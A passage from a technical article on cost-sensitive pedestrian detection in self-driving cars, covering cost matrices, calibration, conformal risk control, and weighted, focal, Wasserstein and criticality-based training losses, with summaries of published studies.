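Outsiders and women rated errors involving people as more severe than passengers and men did, yet the software missed more people when it used the outsiders' and women's cost matrices. Chan and colleagues point out that both groups also gave higher costs to false alarms, which offset some of the extra caution.

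Two imaginary respondents show the effect:

| Respondent | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Ratio | Report a human above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^5 | 10^3 | 100 | 1.0% |
| B | 10^6 | 10^5 | 10 | 9.1% |

B considers a missed person ten times as bad as A does, so B may well have wanted the more careful car. But B also considers a false alarm a hundred times as bad as A does, so B's car needs nine times as high a probability before it reports a person. If a pixel had a 5% chance of being human, A's car would react to it, while B's would treat it as road.

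This explains how higher ratings can lead to less sensitive detection, but it doesn't fully explain the survey result, because outsiders had the higher cost ratio when the alternative was road. The next table compares the two perspectives for each class that could be confused with a human. It gives the probability above which the software reports a human if the object can only be a human or that other class.

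| Alternative to "human" | Passengers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Driveable | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Non-driveable | 28% | 10% |
| Static | 26% | 29% |
| Info | 44% | 33% |
| Dynamic | 50% | 70% |

In a street photograph taken from a car, people often stand in front of buildings, hedges and parked cars. The costs in the static and dynamic rows may therefore determine the labels of most doubtful pixels. These are the only two rows in which outsiders' costs are less cautious.

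Before using a matrix, a team can make such a table for every pair of classes and ask the people who set the costs whether they agree with the thresholds. Someone who rated a missed pedestrian as nearly fatal will probably object to a threshold of 70%.

### Small probabilities and overconfident networks

A high cost for missing people helps only if the network was uncertain about the people it missed. Suppose a network misses 100 people under equal costs. If it gave 80 of them a 10% to 50% probability of being human, a cost ratio of 10 recovers those 80. If it instead gave those 80 a probability below 0.1%, even a ratio of 900 recovers at most the other 20.

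Grimmett and colleagues make this argument for a robot that can either stop or go. The higher the cost of hitting something, the lower the probability of an obstacle must be for the robot to go. Raising the cost prevents most collisions if the classifier gives the obstacles it misses a probability near 50%. If it gives many of them a probability near zero, the robot still drives into those obstacles, and the high cost only adds needless stops. Grimmett and colleagues therefore argue that precision and recall aren't enough for choosing a classifier, because two classifiers can have the same scores but completely different levels of confidence in their mistakes.

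Grimmett and colleagues' mid-2010s paper compares older kinds of classifier than the networks in today's cars. Some use a single boundary between the classes, and others average over many boundaries that fit the training data. These boundaries are close together near the training data and spread apart far from it, so the average is less certain for unfamiliar objects. The paper found that the classifiers that average tend to give more suitable confidence. Averaging several separately trained networks applies the same idea, but it multiplies the computation.

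Overconfidence also weakens the cost ratio in a way that can be worked out. In the two-class case, write the probability of a human as odds, the probability of "human" divided by that of "road". The software reports a human when the odds exceed 1/r, where r is the cost ratio. Suppose the network exaggerates, so that its stated odds are the true odds raised to a power T. The software then reports a human when

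$$(\text{true odds})^T > \frac{1}{r}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \text{true odds} > \frac{1}{r^{1/T}}$$

A cost ratio of r in the matrix therefore has the same effect as a ratio of r^(1/T) applied to the true odds. With T = 2, the network outputs odds of 1 to 100 when the true odds are 1 to 10, so the matrix needs a ratio of 100 to have the intended effect of a ratio of 10.

| Ratio in the matrix | Acts like, if T = 1.5 | Acts like, if T = 2 |
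|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 22 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

This may be why Chan and colleagues needed tenfold steps in the costs to change a network's labels gradually. On a scale from 1 to 10, even the highest ratio would have the effect of a ratio of 3.2 if T were 2, and the threshold would fall only from 50% to 24%. A scale that runs to a million is wide enough to counteract the exaggeration.

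The compensation is only partial, because it depends on the network and not on anything the participants knew. The outsiders' cost ratio of 30 between a missed human and a false alarm on the road would act like a ratio of 5.5 if T were 2. If a team later corrected the network's probabilities but kept the matrix, the ratio would act as the full 30, and the car would report more people and raise more false alarms. Costs that a team found by trial and error on an uncorrected network therefore apply only to that network.

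Grimmett and colleagues recommend making sure the costs are correct, which is usually easier than picking a probability threshold, and letting the decision rule determine the robot's behaviour. They advise against adjusting the costs until the robot behaves as desired. This is good advice if the probabilities are accurate, but inaccurate probabilities can produce the wrong behaviour even when the costs are correct. The remedy is to correct the probabilities first.

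### Calibrating a segmentation network or a detector

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, reverses the exaggeration just described. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant T before the conversion, and the team chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. The division never changes which class is most probable, so it doesn't affect the labels when costs are equal, but it can change many of them when costs are unequal.

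Other methods replace the constant with a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. Platt's method fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. Grimmett and colleagues cite earlier research in which both methods effectively corrected poorly calibrated classifiers.

A network's probabilities can be accurate on average but inaccurate near the thresholds set by the costs. Expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Suppose the gap is 0.1 percentage points for 99% of the pixels, while the other 1% have a stated human probability of 1% but are human 4% of the time. The average gap is only 0.13 points, but the network understates the probability of a human by a factor of four where a cost ratio of 100 changes the label. The team should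 therefore check the probabilities just above and below its thresholds.

Confirming a probability of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 independent cases, and confirming 0.1% to within 0.03 points takes about 43,000. Counting pixels as separate cases doesn't help much, because neighbouring pixels nearly always belong to the same object and are right or wrong together. Many frames of the same pedestrian also amount to little more than one case. A team with only a few thousand pedestrians in its recordings therefore can't verify that a cost ratio of 1,000 works as intended.

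Detectors need more care than segmentation networks. A detector's score threshold usually removes the low probabilities that a high cost ratio relies on, so a team that wants CenterPoint to report people at probabilities above 9% must first lower its score threshold of 0.35. Detectors also often produce several overlapping boxes for one object and keep the one with the highest score. This changes how often a box with a given score contains a real object, so the team should calibrate the scores of the boxes that remain. If the detector scores each class separately, the scores needn't sum to 1, so the team has to derive a probability for "background" or apply a two-class threshold to each class.

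Someone also has to define when a box is correct. Fewer boxes count as correct if the required IoU with the real object is 0.7 instead of 0.5, so a detector calibrated at 0.5 will be overconfident at 0.7. For braking, the limit should depend on how accurate the object's position must be for the planner.

Calibration of the reported boxes does not account for people who have no box. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes with a score of 0.8, and 80 of them contain people. It is perfectly calibrated by this measure, even if it never produced a box for another 200 people in the same images. No cost matrix can recover those 200, because it is applied only to reported boxes. Nor can a cost matrix recover objects for which the network has no class. Chan points out that a segmentation network has to give every unknown object one of the labels it knows. If an overturned trailer gets a 99.9% probability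 of being road, the cost of missing a vehicle is irrelevant.

### Filtering the extra false alarms

A team can also accept a sensitive rule and then remove some of its false alarms. Chan describes a method that applies both the highest-probability rule and one that favours rare classes. For objects detected only by the second rule, a separate classifier uses their shape, their position in the image and the spread of the network's probabilities to predict whether each is likely to be real. Those classified as false are deleted. According to Chan, this significantly reduced the number of overlooked people while limiting false alarms.

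The filter uses information that the per-pixel rule does not, such as an area's shape and position. A human-shaped area on the pavement is more likely to be a person than a thin strip along the edge of a shadow, even if the network gives both a 5% probability of being human. But the filter will sometimes remove a real person, and the probability below which it removes objects implies another cost ratio. If it removes every object with less than a 50% chance of being real, it applies equal costs again and may cancel much of the effect of the unequal costs. The team should set the filter's threshold using the same cost ratio as the per-pixel rule.

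### Fixing a maximum miss rate instead of a price

Some teams may find it easier to say that the software must miss at most 5% of people than to say how many needless stops are as bad as one missed person. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the miss rate within such a limit on average. It works without calibrated probabilities, as long as lowering the threshold never causes the software to miss more people.

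The team collects n scenes that played no part in training and computes, for each threshold t, the share of people that the software misses in each scene. It averages these shares to get m(t). If α is the highest acceptable miss rate, the team picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n\,m(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 stands for the next scene on the road, in which the software might miss everyone. If the next scene comes from the same conditions as the collected ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 scenes, and the expected share of missed people is at most α.

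With 500 scenes, the software may miss an average of up to 4.81% in the collected scenes if the limit is 5%, and up to 0.80% if the limit is 1%. A limit of 0.1% is impossible to guarantee with 500 scenes because the added 1 alone exceeds it. Guaranteeing that limit would take at least 999 scenes with no missed people.

The method can also set the strength of a whole cost matrix. The team first decides how the costs of different errors compare, then multiplies all the costs of missing a human by one factor. Raising this factor never changes the label of a pixel already labelled "human", so the team can raise it until the miss rate meets the limit. In the 2022 test, none of the survey's matrices would have met a limit of 5%, since even with the passengers' costs, the miss rate for people within 20.6 metres was 9.4%.

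The guarantee applies only to an average, so software that misses 1% of all people may still miss 20% of wheelchair users if they are rare enough in the collected scenes. Scenes without people can also make the average misleadingly low. If one scene in ten contains a person and the software misses everyone in half of those, the average miss rate over all scenes is 5%. The team should therefore include only scenes with people in them, and set separate limits for the groups and distances that matter. It should also count a whole drive as one scene, because consecutive frames are too similar to count separately. If the threshold was chosen using scenes from dry summer days, the guarantee does not apply on a wet November night.

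A fixed miss rate also puts no limit on false alarms. If the network is poor, meeting that rate may require a threshold so low that the car brakes for shadows, or no threshold may meet it. If the network improves, the software can still miss 5% of people, with the whole improvement going to fewer false alarms. With fixed costs, a better network can reduce both kinds of error.

Setting a limit on the miss rate also implies a choice of cost ratio. If the probabilities are accurate, a limit that leads to a threshold of 2% implies a ratio of 49, and one that leads to a threshold of 30% implies a ratio of 2.3. A team that prefers to set a miss rate can calculate the implied ratio afterwards and check whether it would defend it.

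## Building class costs into the training loss

A cost-based rule can't correct the error when the network gives a pedestrian almost no probability of being human. Some engineers therefore put the costs into training, so that errors on people change the network more than errors on walls do. Researchers disagree about whether this helps, but most recent comparisons favour ordinary training followed by a cost-based rule, except for small models.

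### Weighted cross-entropy

The simplest method multiplies the cross-entropy of each pixel by a weight w(y) for its true class y. If the network gives that class a probability of q(y), the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -w(y)\,\ln q(y)$$

Without weights, the average loss is lowest when the network's output equals the true frequencies. The weights move this minimum. If p(y) is the true probability of class y, the ideal output becomes

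$$q(y) = \frac{w(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_j w(j)\,p(j)}$$

Suppose a certain kind of blur is a human 10% of the time and road 90% of the time, and human pixels have a weight of 10 and road pixels a weight of 1. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 for human and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for road. The ideal output for "human" is therefore 1 / 1.9, or 52.6%, so the highest-probability rule now picks "human".

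*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) gives the two-class version of this formula. The weighted output passes 50% exactly where the true probability passes the cost threshold, which is 9.1% for a cost ratio of 10. An ideal network therefore produces the same labels whether the team applies the ratio in training or in the decision.

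The weighting does change the probabilities. A planner that used the 52.6% as the chance of a person would overestimate it fivefold. The team can undo this by dividing each output by its class's weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which gives 10% again.

Class weights are also less expressive than a cost matrix. A weight belongs to the true class, so every wrong label for a human costs the same. In the earlier three-class example, mistaking a human for road cost 100, while mistaking one for a pole cost only 5. No single weight for "human" can represent both. With weights of 1 for road, 10 for pole and 100 for human, the ideal outputs for the object that was 60% road, 30% pole and 10% human are about 4%, 22% and 74%. The software then picks "human", whereas it picked "pole" with the full matrix.

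### Focal loss

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues published in 2017, also multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor, but the factor depends on how well the network already does on that pixel or box:

$$\text{loss} = -(1 - q(y))^{\gamma}\,\ln q(y)$$

With γ = 2, focal loss keeps 1% of the ordinary loss for an example whose true class has a predicted probability of 0.9, and 81% when that probability is 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on hard examples, which is useful in detectors because the loss from easy background can otherwise outweigh the loss from the few real objects.

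Focal loss doesn't account for harm, so a doubtful pixel between a hedge and a lawn counts as much as an equally doubtful one between a child and the road. It also means that the network's outputs can't be read directly as probabilities. For the blur that is human 10% of the time, the output with the lowest average focal loss at γ = 2 is about 31%. If a team then applied a cost ratio of 10, an ideal network would report a human whenever the true probability was above about 0.2%, as if the ratio were around 500. Real networks tend to be overconfident, which shifts the outputs in the opposite direction, so the team can't know what effect its ratio has until it has calibrated them.

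### Losses that use the whole matrix

*Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) and *Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Self-Driving with Discrete Wasserstein Training* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) put a full cost matrix into the loss. The two papers share a first author, who is not the Liu of the traffic-sign study. Both use the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between classes. The cost of each move is the severity of mistaking one class for the other.

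If a pixel has a single true label, all the probability has to move to that class. There is only one way to do this, so the loss reduces to

$$\text{loss}(q, y) = \sum_k c(k, y)\,q(k)$$

The Wasserstein loss is the expected cost of the network's output when the true class is y. Suppose two networks both give a car pixel a 50% probability of "car", but one gives the rest to "bus" and the other to "road". Cross-entropy is the same for both. If mistaking a car for a bus costs 1 and mistaking it for road costs 10, the Wasserstein loss is 0.5 for the first network and 5 for the second. This difference answers the objection that Sensoy and colleagues raised against cross-entropy.

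The drawback appears when the true class is uncertain. Averaged over the possible true classes, the loss is

$$\sum_k q(k) \times \text{expected cost}(k)$$

In the three-class example, the expected costs were 13 for "road", 1.1 for "pole" and 1.5 for "human". An output that matches the true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has an average loss of 8.28. The lowest possible average loss is 1.1, which comes from an output of 100% "pole". Minimizing the loss therefore puts all the probability on the label with the lowest expected cost, although the object has only a 30% chance of being a pole.

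Such an output is a decision rather than a probability estimate. The same "100% pole" could come from an obvious pole or from this doubtful object, so the team can't apply a new cost matrix to it, and calibration can't restore the difference between the two objects.

This loss also barely corrects confident mistakes, which were the reason for changing the training. When the network splits all of a human pixel's probability between "human" and "road", the correction to its score for "human" is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of "human". At q = 0.1%, the correction is about 1/250 of what it is at 50%. With cross-entropy, it would be twice as large as at 50%. This may be why the networks in both papers were trained first with cross-entropy and then with the Wasserstein loss.

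### What the Wasserstein papers measured

Both papers used Cityscapes, with 2,975 training images, to compare their own losses with ordinary cross-entropy and an "importance-aware" loss from earlier work by Chen, Gong and Yang. The importance-aware loss gives the highest weight to people and vehicles and the lowest to sky. The table shows IoU for three segmentation networks. The FCN results and the equal-cost rows come from Liu and colleagues' longer paper on reinforced training.

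| Network | Training loss | Person | Motorcycle | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | Cross-entropy | 62.8% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| SegNet | Importance-aware | 84.1% | 22.2% | 65.7% |
| SegNet | Wasserstein, equal costs | 63.0% | 38.2% | 56.3% |
| SegNet | Wasserstein, squared costs | 87.5% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| ENet | Cross-entropy | 65.5% | 38.8% | 58.3% |
| ENet | Importance-aware | 87.7% | 24.1% | 67.5% |
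| ENet | Wasserstein, equal costs | 72.5% | 41.0% | 59.1% |
| ENet | Wasserstein, squared costs | 90.9% | 46.3% | 69.3% |
| FCN | Cross-entropy | 75.4% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| FCN | Importance-aware | 90.4% | 31.5% | 71.9% |
| FCN | Wasserstein, equal costs | 78.3% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| FCN | Wasserstein, squared costs | 90.6% | 56.1% | 72.0% |

These benchmark figures don't test pairwise costs, because both papers set the matrix so that the cost of an error depended only on the true class, as it does with class weights. The squared-cost version beats the importance-aware loss by 2.3 points of mean IoU on SegNet, 1.8 on ENet and 0.1 on FCN. The clearest difference is for motorcycles, where the importance-aware loss made results worse on all three networks.

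The equal-cost rows, which serve as a control, show little or no gain over cross-entropy in mean IoU, so the improvement probably comes from the weights rather than from the form of the loss or the extra training. But the improvement is surprisingly large. Unequal costs normally raise recall and lower precision, and mean IoU fell under every survey matrix in the 2022 test by Chan and colleagues. Here, person IoU rises by 15 to 25 points and mean IoU rises too. Weak cross-entropy baselines are one possible explanation.

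The gains on the other two benchmarks were smaller. On CamVid, a set of driving scenes with 367 training images, FCN's pedestrian IoU was 64.6% with cross-entropy, 69.5% with the importance-aware loss and 73.4% with squared Wasserstein costs. The corresponding mean IoUs were 69.6%, 71.2% and 72.8%. Both papers also report a test in which a network was adapted from scenes in the video game GTA5 to Cityscapes without using Cityscapes labels. Person IoU rose from 61.7% to between 65.4% and 66.2%. The two papers give identical figures for every important class in this test, but their mean IoUs differ. From a baseline of 46.5%, the mean rose to between 47.8% and 48.3% in the longer paper and to between 46.8% and 47.3% in the other.

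Liu and colleagues used pairwise costs in CARLA, a driving simulator. They learned the cost matrix together with a driving policy. The policy lost reward for leaving the lane or the road, and ten times as much for the worst crashes. The average distance between collisions with a person rose from 12.6 to 30.4 km in the training town, from 2.5 to 7.8 km in a new town, and from 9.2 to 28.3 km in new weather. The comparison was with cross-entropy alone, so it doesn't separate the effect of pairwise costs from that of plain class weights.

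A further test compared all three losses in another group's driving system. The car drove 12.4 km per collision with cross-entropy, 15.7 km with the importance-aware loss and 20.7 km with the learned matrix. However, the total distances were only 31.9, 35.2 and 47.5 km. If those totals cover the whole test, each version had two or three collisions, which is too few to rank them.

The learned matrix is also a doubtful measure of harm. The method starts from hand-set costs and gradually replaces them with distances between the network's average internal features for each class. A distance is the same in both directions, so before any normalisation, mistaking a human for road has the same cost as mistaking road for a human. The distance measures how much the network's features differ between two classes, and a person pushing a bicycle may look very much like a cyclist or a parked motorcycle.

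### Counting the same cost twice

A team that trains with a weight of 10 for humans and then applies a cost ratio of 10 to the output has counted the cost twice. Training with this weight multiplies the odds of "human" by 10. The decision rule then reports a human when these inflated odds exceed 1 to 10, which happens when the true odds exceed 1 to 100.

*Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification Part I* (Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro, 2015) expresses the same relation with logarithms. The best score for unequal costs is the best score for equal costs plus the logarithm of the cost ratio. Adding ln 10 (about 2.3) twice gives about 4.6, which is ln 100.

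| Weight in training | Ratio in the decision | Acts like | Reports a human above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 0.4% |

The last row shows how a team can make this mistake without putting a cost into the training. Many training scripts weight classes by their rarity, and Cityscapes has about 25 road pixels for every person pixel. An engineer who adds a cost ratio of 10 to a network trained this way gets the effect of a ratio of 250. Showing the network extra images of people, or leaving out some images without people, has a similar effect.

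*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) contains such a hidden cost ratio. Ferzana trained classifiers to predict failures from short windows of simulated driving. Of 294,000 windows, about 271,000 were normal. Ferzana kept all the failures but only 30,000 of the normal windows, which increased the weight of failures relative to normal windows about ninefold. The "standard" logistic regression also balanced the two classes, which increased that weight by a further factor of 1.3. This baseline therefore behaves as if missing a failure were about 12 times as costly as a false alarm.

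The remedy is to divide the training weights and sampling factors out of the output before applying the cost ratio, or to calibrate on data with realistic class frequencies. Dividing is exact only if the weights had their full effect on the network.

### Do weights last in a large network?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this effect can disappear. They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 small pictures of cats and dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled "dog". After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), they found no clear relation between the weights and the labels. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test picture. Models that differed only in their random starting values agreed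 78% of the time, so changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the starting values did.

When a model is too small to classify every training image correctly, the class weights affect which images it gets wrong. A large network may be able to classify them all correctly, which leaves no such trade-off for the weights to influence. Cross-entropy then keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, and in simple linear networks the decision boundary settles midway between the nearest examples of the two classes, regardless of their weights.

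The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the pictures, because the network could memorise those too. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, each restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the labels the network predicted, unlike giving those examples less weight.

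Even where the weights still work, if their effect depends on the L2 penalty and the number of epochs, a weight of 10 no longer means that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who trains for longer to improve accuracy may change the cost ratio without noticing.

Later work partly explains the finding and narrows its scope. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse it formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises their result for training that stops after a finite number of steps, where weights can still matter by affecting the margin between classes. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) offers a simplified model of the early phase of training. Early stopping is common. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect took over 100 epochs to settle in the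 language model BERT, which engineers usually fine-tune for three or four.

A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect of weighting fades. An L2 penalty restored it for two balanced classes but not when one class was rare, as pedestrians usually are. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect large models less than small ones. It also mentions a remedy, the vector scaling loss, which adjusts the class scores inside the loss instead of multiplying the loss by a weight.

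These experiments mostly involve classifying whole images or sentences. A segmentation network must label millions of pixels per image, many of them on object outlines where even human annotators disagree, so it may never fit its training data perfectly. The effect of class weights probably lasts longer in segmentation, but a team can check this by plotting misses and false alarms after each epoch.

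### Changed training against changed decisions

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, compared the two approaches directly on two large image collections whose classes form a tree. They set the cost of confusing two classes by how far up the tree the classes meet. They then compared five existing methods that built the tree into the training or the network with a network that was trained with ordinary cross-entropy and used a cost-based rule to choose its predictions.

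The specially trained networks seemed to make milder mistakes on average, but mainly because they made additional mild ones. Suppose a network makes ten mistakes with a cost of 5 each. If it makes ten more with a cost of 1 each, the average cost per mistake falls from 5 to 3, although the total rises from 50 to 60. When Karthik and colleagues averaged over all pictures rather than only the mistakes, none of the five methods significantly beat plain cross-entropy, and the cost-based rule did slightly better than cross-entropy.

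Building class costs into the loss also damaged calibration. On the first collection, plain cross-entropy had an expected calibration error of 1.6%. One method replaces the single correct label with probabilities spread over related classes, and its most cost-driven version had an error of 57%, which temperature scaling reduced only to 11%. Milder versions of another method stayed close to cross-entropy.

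The cost-based rule changed few top labels in this study because, as Karthik and colleagues prove, a class with a probability above 50% always keeps its label under tree-based costs. This doesn't apply to driving, because tree-based costs are the same in both directions. If missing a human costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the rule overturns "road" even at a probability of 90%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm that special training does to probabilities than of how much a cost-based rule can achieve with asymmetric costs.

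In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, where a missed case counted 99 times as much as a false alarm. They trained one version with the 99:1 weights in its loss and another without weights, then adjusted the second version's outputs after training. The second version had a lower weighted loss at every epoch and in all five runs, although that measure should favour the first. The best results came within the first ten epochs, so the fading effect of weights does not fully explain the difference. An experiment with the CIFAR image dataset and a different type of network gave the same overall result.

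In Autor and colleagues' explanation, training both finds features that distinguish the classes and sets how readily the output favours one of them. Weights correctly shift how readily the output favours a class, but they can weaken the learning of features. With 99:1 weights, the ideal output for a true probability of 10% is 91.7%, and for 50% it is 99.0%. Two X-rays that differ greatly in risk end up with similar outputs, so learning to tell them apart reduces the loss by less.

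*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tested weighted cross-entropy and other cost-aware training with a separate cost for each example. On the real datasets, none of these methods consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. They clearly helped only on an artificial dataset. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced costs much more than any cost-aware training of the last stage alone.

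### When the model is too small

There is a good argument for including costs in training when the model can't represent the true probabilities. Finocchiaro and colleagues construct a case in which the true probability of the positive class depends on the ratio of two measurements, x₁/x₂. The best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0 at equal costs, but it becomes the sloping line x₁ = −1.15 x₂ when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

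A linear model trained without costs learns the vertical line. Changing the threshold later moves this line left or right but can't tilt it. The boundary should be at about −0.12 when x₂ = 0.1 and at −1.15 when x₂ = 1, so no vertical line is right for both. A linear model trained with a suitable cost-sensitive loss can learn the slope directly. A larger model could learn the true probabilities, and then changing the threshold would be enough.

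Finocchiaro and colleagues found a similar gap on public classification datasets, particularly with very simple models, and they don't recommend cost-sensitive losses in general. The result for simple models matters for driving because a network has to be small enough to fit the car's computer and finish within a fraction of a second. An older example from object detection is the face detector by Viola and Jones, which combines many very simple classifiers. They trained it without costs and moved the threshold afterwards. The detector was very successful, but according to Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro, nothing guarantees that this method gives the best detector, since the training aims to get the boundary right only for equal costs.

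In Ferzana's robot study, the benefit depended on the classifier. The fixed weights were 1 for a normal window, 3 for a path deviation and 11 for a near-miss, in which the robot came within 0.8 metres of an obstacle. The main simulation produced no collisions, so near-misses were the severe failures. Missed cost is the total cost of the failures that the classifier overlooked.

| Classifier | Recall of severe failures, standard | Recall, weighted | Missed cost, standard | Missed cost, weighted |
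|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.851 | 0.985 | 1,940 | 313 |
| Neural network | 0.991 | 0.997 | 124 | 56 |
| Random forest | 0.994 | 0.999 | 72 | 10 |
| Boosted trees | 0.998 | 1.000 | 24 | 7 |

Weighting raised recall by 13 percentage points for logistic regression, the simplest model, and by 0.2 points for boosted trees. Switching from logistic regression to boosted trees, with the weights unchanged, raised recall more than weighting the logistic regression did. Weighting also removed most of the missed cost that remained with the better models, though that amount was small.

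The gain for logistic regression also came with many more false alarms, as the share of normal windows it flagged rose from 14% to 33%. With the full 271,000 normal windows, about four alarms in five would have been false. Moving the threshold of a standard model instead gave a recall of 0.918 with 24% of normal windows flagged. Both the recall and the false-alarm rate were lower this way, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

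Ferzana compared fixed weights with weights that also depended on the robot's situation. Before Ferzana matched the false-alarm rates, the situation-dependent weights reached a recall of 0.998, against 0.985 for the fixed weights. At equal false-alarm rates, the recalls were 0.986 and 0.984. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from raising more alarms, which changing the threshold can also do.

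### Choosing where to put the costs

When a team can check a large network's probabilities, the costs belong in the decision rule. This mainly requires the probabilities to be calibrated, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also warns.

Costs in the training loss make sense for a small model or a system that never outputs probabilities. A team may also need class weights just to get the network to learn a rare class at all. In that case, the team can train with moderate weights, divide them out of the output, calibrate, and apply the harm-based costs once, in the decision rule.

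| Where the costs are | When it suits | Signs that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Large network, reliable probabilities, costs that may change | Raising the ratio adds false alarms but recovers few people, because the missed people have probabilities near zero |
| Training loss | Small model, or no probabilities in the output | Weights of 10 and 100 give the same labels, or the balance of misses and false alarms shifts with the number of epochs |
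| Both | Rare class that the network otherwise fails to learn | Far more false alarms than the cost ratio implies |

To find out whether weighted training is worth the effort, the team should train one network with weights and one without, set their thresholds so that both raise the same number of false alarms on held-out drives, and count the people each one misses. If the counts are about equal, the weights have had no more effect than changing the threshold would.

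A team can check whether it has counted the cost twice by looking at the objects that barely pass the threshold. With a cost ratio of 10, about one in eleven of them should be human. If the fraction is closer to one in a hundred, the class weight from training is probably still inflating the model's scores.

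## Weighting each object by its danger during training

A class weight raises the training loss equally for a pedestrian 8 metres ahead of a car and one 80 metres ahead, although at 30 mph the car would reach the first in 0.6 seconds and the second in six. Few pedestrians in driving data are in immediate danger. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) counted about 7,700 pedestrians in the validation images of nuScenes and classed only 159 as critical. About 98% of the pedestrians a class weight would apply to were therefore not critical.

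Giving each object its own weight avoids this. Driving datasets often record where each object is and how fast it moves, so a team can calculate the danger to each pedestrian before training. The detector doesn't need this calculation on the road.

### Time to collision from reachable positions

A simple way to compute time to collision is to extend both parties' current movement in a straight line and find when they meet. By that calculation, someone standing still at the kerb is in no danger. Lyssenko and colleagues instead use reachable sets. A reachable set R(τ) contains every position that a person or car could occupy after τ seconds, however unlikely. The time to collision is the earliest moment at which the two sets overlap:

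$$\text{TTC} = \min\{\tau : R_{\text{car}}(\tau) \cap R_{\text{pedestrian}}(\tau) \neq \emptyset\}$$

The car's set comes from a constant-velocity model that keeps it in its lane, while the pedestrian's set allows for acceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian is standing 15 metres ahead, 2 metres to the side of its path. If she can accelerate at 2 m/s², she could move 2.25 metres in the 1.5 seconds the car needs to reach her. The time to collision is therefore just under 1.5 seconds, even though she is standing still.

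This measure has a blind spot when the car moves slowly, because its reachable set is then small and the time to collision can be long even for someone right in front of it. Lyssenko and colleagues therefore add the distance d. They convert the time t and the distance into scores between 0 and 1 and combine them into a criticality κ:

$$\kappa_c = 1 - \frac{t^2}{t_{\max}^2} \qquad \kappa_d = 1 - \frac{d^2}{d_{\max}^2} \qquad \kappa = \frac{2\kappa_c + \kappa_d}{3}$$

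The scores are zero beyond the limits t_max and d_max. Time counts double because it accounts for movement. The table uses invented limits of 5 seconds and 50 metres.

| Situation | Distance | Time to collision | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 30 mph | 8 m | 0.6 s | 0.98 |
| Car at 30 mph | 30 m | 2.2 s | 0.75 |
| Car at 30 mph | 80 m | 6 s | 0 |
| Car almost stationary | 8 m | Over 5 s | 0.32 |

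### Where the weight enters the loss

Lyssenko and colleagues put κ into the exponent of the focal loss. With the usual γ = 2, and leaving out a constant factor, the loss for a pedestrian to whom the detector gives a probability of q becomes

$$\text{loss} = -(1 - q)^{2 - \kappa}\,\ln q$$

For κ = 0 this is the ordinary focal loss. For a fully critical pedestrian, with κ = 1, the loss changes as follows:

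| Probability given to the pedestrian | Focal loss | Adapted loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.51 | 4.56 | 1.01 times |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 2.07 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 times |

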